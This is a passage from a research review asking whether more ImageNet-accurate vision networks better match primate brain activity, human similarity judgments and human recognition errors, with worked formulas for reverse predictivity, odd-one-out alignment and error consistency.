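Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* that researchers never agreed on what makes a model good, used how well it predicts brain activity as a stand-in, and then tuned their models too closely to that measure. In the paper's main example, the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit they were supposed to explain.

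*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tested what a high score requires by adjusting data step by step to maximise their similarity to neural recordings. High scores did not guarantee that the data carried task information in the way the neurons did. The problem was especially severe for CKA, but also affected some forms of cross-validated regression. Qian and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2024), who found that conclusions about how well networks match brains depend heavily on the similarity measure.

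High predictivity is also weak evidence about why a model matches the brain. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare vision models, language models and models trained on both images and text. The pattern of scores across early and late visual areas was very similar in humans and macaques. Because macaques have no language, a language model's success at predicting visual activity does not show that language organises the visual cortex.

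A more demanding test is to use a model to design images that will activate particular neurons. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that models that predict neural responses well can fail this test. The readout only has to work on natural images to predict well, but control requires changing an image in the direction of the readout's weights. Natural images vary little in some directions, so errors in the weights there may barely affect prediction but still ruin control.

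These objections weaken claims of growth and plateau more than claims of decline, since they mostly concern high scores that are weaker evidence than they seem. But a falling score is also ambiguous if the decline depends on the measure or the amount of data.

### Predicting the network from the brain

A readout can give near-zero weight to units it does not need, so with enough data a network can gain many features that the brain lacks without losing brain predictivity. If accurate networks only added unfamiliar cues to the features they share with IT, their brain predictivity should therefore stay level. For the explanation from Serre's laboratory to account for the decline, the new cues must replace or weaken the shared features, or make them harder to read out.

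Reverse predictivity can detect the extra features by measuring how well recorded brain activity predicts the activity of a model's units. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced the measure for macaque IT, and the journal version followed in 2026. For each unit, researchers fit a weighted sum of the recorded neurons' activity and test it on held-out images. A high score means that the neurons carry the unit's information in a form that a linear readout can use.

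York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the use of 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. An earlier analysis, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), used 288 IT sites in two macaques. The animals viewed the 1,320 images while telling apart each of the 45 possible pairs of objects.

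The best networks explained about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but they often contained units that IT activity could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's, they found similar scores in both directions. Noise or a small sample of neurons alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the asymmetry between the networks and IT, since both would also affect the comparison between monkeys.

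Activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicts some of the models' units well ("common" units) and others poorly ("unique" units). In the earlier analysis, the top tenth of units was significantly better than the bottom tenth at predicting how well people and macaques told the objects apart. The asymmetry appeared in AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

A small part of a network may account for much of its resemblance to the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human visual cortex. These dimensions differ from common units, because a dimension can combine many units. But the findings on both suggest that a network can predict brain activity well even if much of its own activity has no close match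 in the brain.

### Whether the asymmetry grows with accuracy

The most direct evidence on this point is in Muzellec's talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, which reports that increasing a model's capacity or optimising it for a single task raised brain predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. The same change could therefore look like growth on one measure and decline on the other.

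This suggests that the asymmetry grows as engineers pursue accuracy on one task, but it does not establish that the asymmetry grows with ImageNet accuracy itself. Reverse predictivity also depends on the number of independent features in a network, which is often higher in larger networks. According to the same abstract, networks trained for several behaviourally meaningful goals improved in both directions, so better performance does not have to widen the gap.

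Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect of dimensionality directly. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the strengths of the network's activity patterns fell from the strongest to the weakest:

*λᵢ* ∝ *i*^(−*α*)

A larger *α* means that a few strong patterns account for more of the network's activity. In the networks with the largest *α*, IT explained 29% of the variance in the average unit, compared with 12% in the network without the penalty. The researchers used no brain data in training.

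They combined the two directions into one score, with *F* for the variance that the network explains in the brain and *R* for the variance that the brain explains in the network:

combined score = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

This score rose from about 20% to 31%. The loss of ordinary brain predictivity was probably substantial, although the researchers describe it as modest. By the formula, *F* would be about 60% when *R* is 12% and the combined score is 20%, but about 33% when *R* is 29% and the combined score is 31%. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded and averaged over networks.

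The experiment shows that changing how a network distributes its activity can more than double reverse predictivity. The penalised networks use fewer effective dimensions, which leaves less for the neurons to predict. A low reverse score may therefore reflect many independent features as well as a reliance on features the brain lacks. To show that accuracy itself widens the asymmetry, researchers would need to compare networks that differ in accuracy but have similar dimensionality.

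### What comparisons between animals suggest

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep regression but choose its form more carefully. It proposes comparing a model with a brain using the same kind of mapping that best relates one animal's brain to another's. The mapping should be just flexible enough to predict responses in the same brain area of another animal, and it should work in both directions.

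They first tested this on copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. In the middle layers, a linear mapping from one copy's outputs predicted another's only moderately well, which understated how alike the copies were. The sums that the units compute were close to linearly related between copies, but each unit then applies a nonlinear function that disrupted this relationship. Predictions improved considerably when the researchers reversed the function, applied a linear mapping to the sums and then reapplied the function.

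This function can therefore produce a low score from a linear readout even when two systems compute nearly the same thing, and it could lower some reverse predictivity scores. The function is less likely to explain the 12% in the SimCLR experiment, because Kostousov and colleagues measured units before it was applied. However, the neurons' firing rates had still passed through their own nonlinear process.

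Thobani and colleagues also challenge the view that accurate prediction requires a mapping too lenient to distinguish brain areas. To measure how well a mapping separates areas, they used

specificity = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different individuals, and *b* is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6, specificity is 0.5. A very strict mapping that pairs individual units can score badly because it makes even the same area look different from one individual to the next.

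In human fMRI, ordinary linear regression best predicted the same area in another person and best separated different areas. In recordings from 31 mice, a mapping that allowed for the nonlinear function predicted better. Linear brain scores therefore carry some information, at least for fMRI, but the direction of prediction also matters. Predicting the brain from the models hardly separated several networks with different spatial arrangements of units, while predicting the models from the brain separated them clearly.

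Thobani and colleagues did not test whether either score changes with ImageNet accuracy. They also warn that recording only some of an animal's neurons may affect predictions from brain to model. The symmetry between monkeys partly eases this concern for IT, but a model unit that cannot be predicted from a few hundred recording sites may still correspond to neurons the electrodes missed.

### Equal scores from different brain signals

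Networks can also predict the brain's response equally well while predicting different parts of it. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, using fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They studied visual areas from V1 to hV4, the human counterpart of V4.

They split the repeated scans into two halves and found the patterns of activity in one half that reliably predicted the other. These patterns formed a reference for each brain area, with more weight on the patterns that recurred most consistently. The first three accounted for 88.6% of the weight on average. The researchers then predicted the area's responses from a network or from another person's brain, and measured how far the predictions covered the reference:

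coverage of the first *k* patterns = Σ *ωⱼcⱼ* / Σ *ωⱼ*

Here *ωⱼ* is the weight of pattern *j*, and *cⱼ* runs from 0 if the predictions miss the pattern to 1 if they fully include it. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a network that recovers all of the first pattern, half of the second and none of the third has a coverage of 0.65. Predictions from other people's brains covered 96% of the first pattern and an average of 87% across the first ten.

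Nakamura and colleagues then compared trained networks with untrained copies whose prediction scores were within 0.01 of theirs. Average coverage was still 0.149 higher in the trained networks. The difference in coverage exceeded a threshold based on the variation between people in 23 of the 29 pairs, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

Networks could therefore get better or worse at capturing the right signals while the score plateaus. The study does not show which happens, because it compared trained networks with untrained ones, not more accurate networks with less accurate ones. It also left out the later areas that correspond to macaque IT. High coverage shows only that the predictions include the right patterns of activity, not that the network as a whole resembles the brain.

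*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model must match both behaviour and internal activity as closely as one individual matches another. This would make a plateau easier to interpret by showing whether the remaining gap between model and brain is larger than the differences between individual brains.

### An experiment to separate decline from plateau

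Researchers could settle much of this dispute by training several families of networks with one method and varying their size, data and training length. Enough of these networks would have to exceed 70% ImageNet accuracy, because the reported trends diverge there. Researchers should also run the same tests on the ready-made networks that showed a decline. If only the ready-made networks showed it again, differences in training would be a more likely cause than accuracy.

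The fitted trend should be free to rise, level off or fall:

score = *a* + *bA* + *c* × max(0, *A* − *A*₀)

*A* is accuracy on relabelled ImageNet images, and *A*₀ is a turning point chosen before the analysis. The slope is *b* below the turning point and *b* + *c* above it. A clearly negative *b* + *c* would mean decline, and a value close to zero, estimated with little uncertainty, would mean a plateau. The fit should use all networks and give each family its own starting level *a*, so that differences between families do not create a false trend.

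The macaque recordings with 22,248 photographs would be a good starting point for the experiment. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* estimates each site's reliability from 100 further images, shown about 30 times each, and finds that about half of the IT sites in each monkey were reliable. Two monkeys are too few to show that a small trend holds for macaques in general, so the experiment would need more animals.

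Researchers should fit the readouts with perhaps 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 images, and allow them to combine several layers. If the decline disappeared with more images, a shortage of data would have caused it. If it persisted, and coverage of the brain's reliable signals also fell, the more accurate networks would be losing something they once shared with IT. A stable score with falling reverse predictivity would instead mean that the networks had kept the shared features and added others.

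As a first test, Gokce and colleagues could repeat their analysis of accuracy and brain predictivity for networks above 70% accuracy instead of above 40%. This would need no new training or recordings.

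## Whether more accurate models judge similarity as people do

A network could predict IT responses less well than another and still group objects as people do. Similarity judgments test this grouping, so they are more direct evidence than brain recordings of whether accurate networks have humanlike concepts.

### The odd-one-out task

Most of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, each with a concrete name such as "cat" or "table". A participant sees images of three different kinds of object and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which pair the person considers most similar and avoids rating scales, which people might use differently. Hebart and colleagues, who built the collection, first gathered 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers. The public set has since grown to 4.7 million choices.

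Some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, have an obvious answer. People disagree about others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, which limits how accurate any model can be. If 17 of 25 people leave out the same image, a model can match at most 68% of the 25 answers. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and put the highest possible odd-one-out accuracy at 67.22%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

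A network that only processes images cannot answer the question, so researchers read its choice off its representations. They compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which depends on the direction of the two lists of numbers and not on their overall size:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A network's odd one out among three images is the one that isn't in the most similar pair. For example, a layer might have just two units, one for animals and one for the colour green, and represent a lizard as (2, 3), a leaf as (0, 3) and a dog as (3, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.83 for lizard and leaf, 0.55 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog. The network's odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would leave out the leaf.

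### Almost no relation to ImageNet accuracy

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, applied this test to dozens of ready-made networks. ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy correlated at only 0.099. The number of parameters made no difference either. The results were much the same on two smaller datasets, in which people had arranged images on a screen by similarity.

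The task format does not explain the weak correlation. The researchers also built triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs. Two images in each triplet came from one broad class, such as vehicles, and the third came from another, so the labels determined the correct answer. On these triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. More accurate networks are evidently better at grouping images by labelled class. THINGS triplets contain three different kinds of object, and people have to decide which kinds are related.

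The training objective clearly affected how often models agreed with people. Two versions of ResNet-50 had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained with label smoothing, which discourages complete confidence in any label, agreed with people on 45.8% of choices (77.6% accuracy), while the one trained with an objective based on cosine similarity agreed on 52.8% (77.9% accuracy). The test also uses cosines, which may explain part of the second network's advantage.

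Among networks that learned without labels, those whose training also pushed apart the representations of different photographs scored higher. SimCLR, which is trained this way, scored 47.3%, compared with 42.3% for SwAV, which is not, even though SwAV's ImageNet accuracy was higher (74.9% versus 69.7%).

The only group in which more accurate networks agreed with people less often was the set of about ten trained on images paired with text, including the CLIP family.

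### What a learned transformation recovers

Muttenthaler and colleagues then asked how much agreement they could gain without retraining the networks. They multiplied each representation by a matrix *W*, which can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them. They chose *W* to make the human choices as probable as possible, where the probability that images *a* and *b* form the most similar pair is

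*P*(*a*, *b*) = exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / (sum of exp(*S*) over the three pairs)

*S* is the dot product of two transformed representations. The researchers fitted *W* to triplets from some of the objects and tested it on triplets from the others.

In the lizard example, tripling just the number for "animal" raises the cosine similarity of lizard and dog to 0.89 and lowers that of lizard and leaf to 0.45, so the leaf becomes the odd one out. (Dot products give the same answer here.) The network had the information about animals from the start, but it gave greenness too much weight.

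Agreement rose substantially in real networks too:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-13 | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 69.9% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 77.7% | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, about 21,000 categories | 83.8% | 44.6% | 56.5% |
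| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images paired with text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The untransformed score can be a poor guide. Before the transformation, both ViT-B/16 vision transformers agree with people less often than AlexNet does, but the one trained on more categories overtakes AlexNet afterwards. The fitted matrices also improved agreement on the two arrangement datasets, which were not used to fit them, so the matrices had captured something general about how people judge similarity.

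A linear transformation cannot add information that a representation lacks, so these networks must already contain much of what people use to compare objects, but with different weights. Training for classification does little to make those weights match people's, because the final layer applies its own weights and can determine an object's category from a direction that barely affects the cosine similarities.

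After the same transformation, the relation between the image-text networks' ImageNet accuracy and their agreement with human similarity judgments went from negative to slightly positive. This suggests that the more accurate networks had not lost the relevant information.

Even so, some dimensions of human similarity judgments are hard to recover from the networks. The researchers used a model of human choices that describes each object by 45 dimensions, and tried to predict those dimensions from each network's activity. For most networks, these predictions explained over 70% of the variance in the most important dimensions, but less in the minor ones. Networks represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet.

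After the transformation, ViT-G/14 and every image-text network scored between about 60% and 61.5%, while the model of human choices reached 64%. The image-text networks' scores hardly differed even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and the researchers doubted that more images alone would close the gap.

The transformation raised the correlation between the networks' scores and their ImageNet accuracy, but only to about 0.22. Two sets of ResNets, each with 50-, 101- and 152-layer versions, show how the trend can depend on which networks are tested. In one set, accuracy rose with depth from 76.9% to 79.3% while the transformed score stayed at about 56%. In the other, which came from a different source, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3% and the transformed score fell from 53.7% to 50.7%.

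### A decline in low-level similarity

People can also judge how much a picture has changed. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) studied these judgments in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, using a dataset called BAPPS. In each trial, a person sees a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, such as one blurred and one noisy, and picks the version closer to the original. All three patches have the same content, so knowing which kinds of object go together doesn't help.

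A network counts as choosing the version whose activity differs less from the original's, with the differences added up over several layers. Its score on a trial is the share of people who made the same choice. If four of five people choose the blurred patch, the network scores 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the noisy one. These scores are averaged over trials and multiplied by 100. Because people disagree, the highest possible score is 73.9 rather than 100. An untrained network scores 64.3.

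The researchers trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. The score rose with accuracy at first and then fell:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy at 64 × 64 | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|
| Best networks in the main comparison | 20–40% | About 69–70 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |

AlexNet scored 68.9, higher than all the modern networks in their standard form. Some very shallow ResNets trained for only a few passes through ImageNet reached 70.2, as high as earlier networks trained directly on the human judgments.

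Kumar and colleagues varied depth, width, training length and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately within an architecture, and each time the score peaked at a modest accuracy and then fell. This is stronger evidence of a decline than a comparison of ready-made networks, because differences between families of networks cannot have produced the whole trend. In the comparison of standard and shallow designs, a six-layer ResNet had the peak score of 69.1, and EfficientNet-B5 scored 1.9 points lower. That drop is small in absolute terms, but it is about 40% of what the six-layer network had gained over an untrained one.

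The researchers found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its perceptual score, which counts against the explanation that good classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise because these don't change an object's category. Low-scoring networks also did not necessarily rely more on fine detail to classify images. The later layers don't seem to be the cause either, since in ResNets they matched human judgments better than the earlier layers did. Comparing whole-image statistics instead of individual positions raised the scores. The researchers also examined skip connections, which pass activity around some layers, and the number of ImageNet categories, but the cause remained unclear.

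### The same choice for different reasons

Odd-one-out accuracy measures how often a model's choices match people's, regardless of the reasons behind them. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties that drove the choices. They used the 4.7 million human judgments and 20 million simulated judgments from VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014. From each set they derived a small set of dimensions that predicted the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

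Two raters labelled each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. "Round" and "green" are visual, for example, while "food-related" is semantic. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual or mixed ones dominated in the network.

The network's similarities and people's correlated at 0.55, and a few pairs of dimensions at up to 0.80, but even well-matched dimensions differed on particular images. The network's "animal" dimension, for example, had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most to each choice, and found many triplets on which the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions. A network might group a lemon with a banana because both are yellow, while people group them because both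 are fruit. Given a lemon, a yellow ball and a plum, the network would then group the lemon with the ball, while people would group it with the plum.

The visual bias also appeared in a ResNet-50, a DenseNet, Barlow Twins (which learns without labels) and CLIP. It was smaller in CLIP, so learning from text may reduce it, but CLIP differs from the others in both its data and its objective. Five networks are too few to show whether the bias changes with accuracy.

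*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found a link between the dimensions a model shares with other models and its agreement with human choices. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model grouped images by category, so sorting objects into named categories is only part of what the networks share with people.

### Coarse and fine distinctions

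THINGS triplets mix easy and hard comparisons, which can hide differences between the two. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Levels, a dataset with three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain images from three broadly different categories, fine triplets contain three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets contain two images from one class and one from another.

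| Triplet | Agreement among people | Low-scoring network | High-scoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1% (ViT-B classifier) | 57.4% (DINOv2) |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0% (ViT-B classifier) | 62.9% (DINOv1) |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4% (CapPa, a captioning network) | 93.7% (ViT-L classifier) |

A network's score can be higher than the level of agreement among people because the researchers compared its choices with the majority choice, which is less erratic than one person's.

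The classifiers did best on class boundaries, which they are trained to find. On coarse triplets, the ViT-B classifier was barely better than guessing. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, probably because the images shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

The researchers conclude that networks capture similarity among closely related things but miss the broader organisation of human concepts. Their results support this better for the ViT-B classifier than for DINOv2, which learned without labels. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the level of agreement among people, the classifier scores 0.39 on fine triplets and 0.10 on coarse ones, while DINOv2 scores 0.75 and 0.84.

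Networks also differed from people in which coarse and fine comparisons they were uncertain about. People take longer over triplets they are unsure about, but their response times on coarse and fine triplets had almost no correlation with the networks' uncertainty, measured by how evenly matched the three similarities were. The correlation was moderate on class-boundary triplets, between 0.21 and 0.43. Retraining the networks on human judgments improved both their choices and the match with response times.

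In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) give a reason to care about coarse similarity in particular. They compared two supervised vision transformers with DINOv2, DINOv3 and two networks trained on images and text, CLIP and SigLIP. From each network they extracted "features", patterns of activity that ideally each correspond to one concept. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described it in words.

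On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the supervised ViT-B scored 86 and the four newer networks scored between 71 and 80. Higher ImageNet accuracy did not make features easier to understand; the correlation was −0.48, which is not significant with six networks. Agreement with people on coarse similarity, measured with THINGS, correlated with the clicking score at 0.84. For fine similarity, the correlation was −0.41 on one dataset and 0.20 on Levels.

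These results conflict with the 2025 ones in one respect. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the lowest coarse agreement in a ViT-B classifier and the highest in DINOv2. In the study by Colin and colleagues, the clicking score rated the ViT-B classifier's features the most understandable and DINOv2's the least. If the two networks had kept the same positions on coarse agreement in that study, coarse agreement could not have correlated positively with the clicking score. The studies may have used differently trained versions of ViT-B or read the similarities from different layers. Until someone resolves this, it is unsafe to say that newer networks as a group agree with people better or worse on coarse similarity than supervised classifiers do.

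### Multimodal language models

Models that process language can answer the odd-one-out question directly. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such answers about the 1,854 THINGS objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the answers came from ChatGPT-3.5, which works only with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images.

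The answers yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret, including "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". These dimensions were similar but not identical to human ones, and they matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that accept images agreed with human choices more consistently than the others.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models based on language models best accounted for people's similarity judgments across pictures and language. Text contains many statements about which things belong together, so a model can learn from it that a lizard is an animal regardless of its color.

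These answers are not directly comparable with cosines from a vision network. A model might predict that people would leave out the leaf and give that answer, even if its image representations place the lizard near the leaf. Strong language ability also does not guarantee close agreement with people. On Levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better, but clearly worse than vision networks retrained on human judgments.

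### Which kinds of similarity follow accuracy

Greater accuracy improves agreement with people most when similarity means belonging to the same category, as the CIFAR-100 triplets and the classifiers' scores on class boundaries indicate. The strongest evidence of a decline comes from judgments of distorted patches, where the researchers changed one training factor at a time. That decline shows that better classifiers can become less humanlike in how they register small visual changes, but it provides little evidence about concepts.

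Models with higher ImageNet accuracy do not generally match people's judgments of similarity between different kinds of object any better or worse. Improvements have come mainly from other training objectives, broader data and language. Because these often accompany higher accuracy, accuracy can look like the cause. The lack of a trend is evidence against a general decline in humanlike concepts, and equally against the expectation that better ImageNet classification will produce such concepts by itself.

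## Whether more accurate models make human mistakes

Naming an object has a right answer, unlike judging similarity, so researchers can also check whether a model and a person misname the same pictures. Two observers who each name 80% of a set correctly may miss the same pictures or completely different ones. If models become more humanlike as they improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes should be ones that people also make.

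### What error consistency counts

Error consistency uses only one fact about each answer, whether it was right or wrong. Two observers agree on a picture if both name it correctly or both name it wrongly, even if their wrong answers differ. Some of this agreement is chance. If two observers have accuracies *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share of pictures equal to

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

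Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.68. If they agree on 84 pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.50. A κ of 1 means they miss exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

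Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain error consistency between equally accurate observers using a model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answers the rest independently. The error consistency equals the share copied, so 0.50 corresponds to copying the person's result on half the pictures.

### The ceiling that accuracy sets

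When accuracies differ, perfect agreement is impossible. Suppose people name 80% of the pictures correctly and a model names 95%. In the best case, people also miss every picture that the model misses. The two still disagree on 15% of the pictures, so the observed agreement cannot exceed 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.77, and the highest possible score is therefore

κ = (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.35

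The same calculation for other accuracies, with people always at 80%, gives these limits:

| Model's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

A perfect model scores 0 against anyone who makes mistakes. Part of any fall in score above human accuracy is therefore arithmetic and is not evidence about representations. The highest possible score also rises as a weak model approaches human accuracy, so models that always scored half the maximum would seem to become more humanlike up to human accuracy and less humanlike beyond it.

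The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that when the true κ is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and wider for very accurate observers. Estimates also tend to be too low when there are few pictures and accuracy is near perfect, because the score is 0 in any sample where one observer makes no errors.

### What more training data changed

The first results showed no general link between accuracy and humanlike errors. *Beyond accuracy* compared sixteen convolutional networks with people on four kinds of picture. The errors of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more humanlike on filled silhouettes but less humanlike on ordinary photographs. There was no trend on line drawings or on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On the shape-and-texture pictures, the score for similarity to human errors was 0.080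 for AlexNet and 0.068 for the much more accurate ResNet-50, compared with 0.331 between people. The decline on ordinary photographs is weak evidence, because people and networks both averaged about 96% accuracy there and the human data came from only two observers.

These networks had all been trained on ImageNet. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) added models trained on up to 940 million images. It tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with blur or added noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that interrupted further processing, and chose one of 16 categories.

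On five of the seventeen picture sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and shape-and-texture conflicts), people were more accurate than most models. On these sets, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, and models trained on far more data came much closer to people. On sketches, a few of these models shared more errors with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where models were more accurate than people, greater accuracy did not increase error consistency, and a large gap between models and people remained.

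The ceiling would explain some of this pattern, since improving a model raises its ceiling if it is less accurate than people and lowers it if it is more accurate. But accuracy and the amount of data did not fully explain the results. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall and had poor error consistency. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text, had the best error consistency of the data-rich models, and its accuracy was close to people's. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find what made CLIP different. Training a ResNet-50 on labels that CLIP had produced made it no more robust, and training one with CLIP's objective gave poor results on the altered pictures. They found that the objective and the architecture mattered in combination.

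Networks also shared more errors with each other than people shared with each other, but their errors did not converge on those of people. In the 2020 comparison, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 scored 0.793 for shared errors despite their very different depths. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. The gap between people and models remained, but each model's interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. They also point out that two people usually differ less in accuracy than a person and a model do, so the maximum possible score is usually higher between two people.

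### Models that outperform people on unfamiliar distortions

Large web collections contain many blurred and noisy pictures, so a model may do well on such pictures because it trained on similar ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that these collections are unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

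Li and colleagues conclude that better performance on such pictures now indicates less humanlike vision, and they think the models probably use background pixels, among other cues. Their scores don't fully support this conclusion, because a model that does far better than people must have low error consistency whatever cues it uses. The range of error consistency has also stayed the same since 2021, so several years of progress in accuracy brought no clear progress on this measure, but no decline either.

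### How far models are from the limit

Accuracy limits how high a model's error consistency can be, so researchers need to know the highest possible score at each accuracy to tell whether a difference between models is real. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated this maximum for the 2021 benchmark in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They kept the human results fixed and, for every condition and every possible number of correct answers, chose which pictures an ideal imitator should get right to maximise its average error consistency with the observers. They then combined the conditions into a Pareto front.

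A model's error consistency with people can be at most 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%, and this maximum falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. People average only 0.43 with one another, at 72% accuracy. A model that fails only on the pictures most people miss agrees with each person more than people agree with one another, because each person also makes some mistakes that nobody else makes.

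Current models are far below the front. A large open version of CLIP scored 0.28 at 78% accuracy, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters scored 0.26 at 80%. If the benchmark were a single test, a model with 78% accuracy could reach 0.84 against people with 72% accuracy. The mismatch in accuracy is larger in some conditions than on average, but the ceiling is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall for models this close to human accuracy.

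### Blurring the pictures

Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test pictures before giving them to the model removed much of the shortfall. They did not change the model, and people still saw the original pictures.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 |
| CLIP, original pictures | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP, pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 75% | 0.35 |
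| CLIP, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 |

Imagen is an image generator that researchers had also used as a classifier. According to Wolff and colleagues, earlier work had suggested that its errors were unusually humanlike because it had learned to generate images. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking CLIP's input the same way made its errors more humanlike than Imagen's, so the lower resolution is enough to explain Imagen's advantage. A more direct test would run a generative classifier at full resolution and see whether its errors become less humanlike.

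Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level, which raises the maximum error consistency it can reach. Its error consistency rose because the additional errors were largely on pictures that people also miss. If CLIP had lost six points of accuracy on random pictures, its error consistency would have fallen to about 0.24 by the formula.

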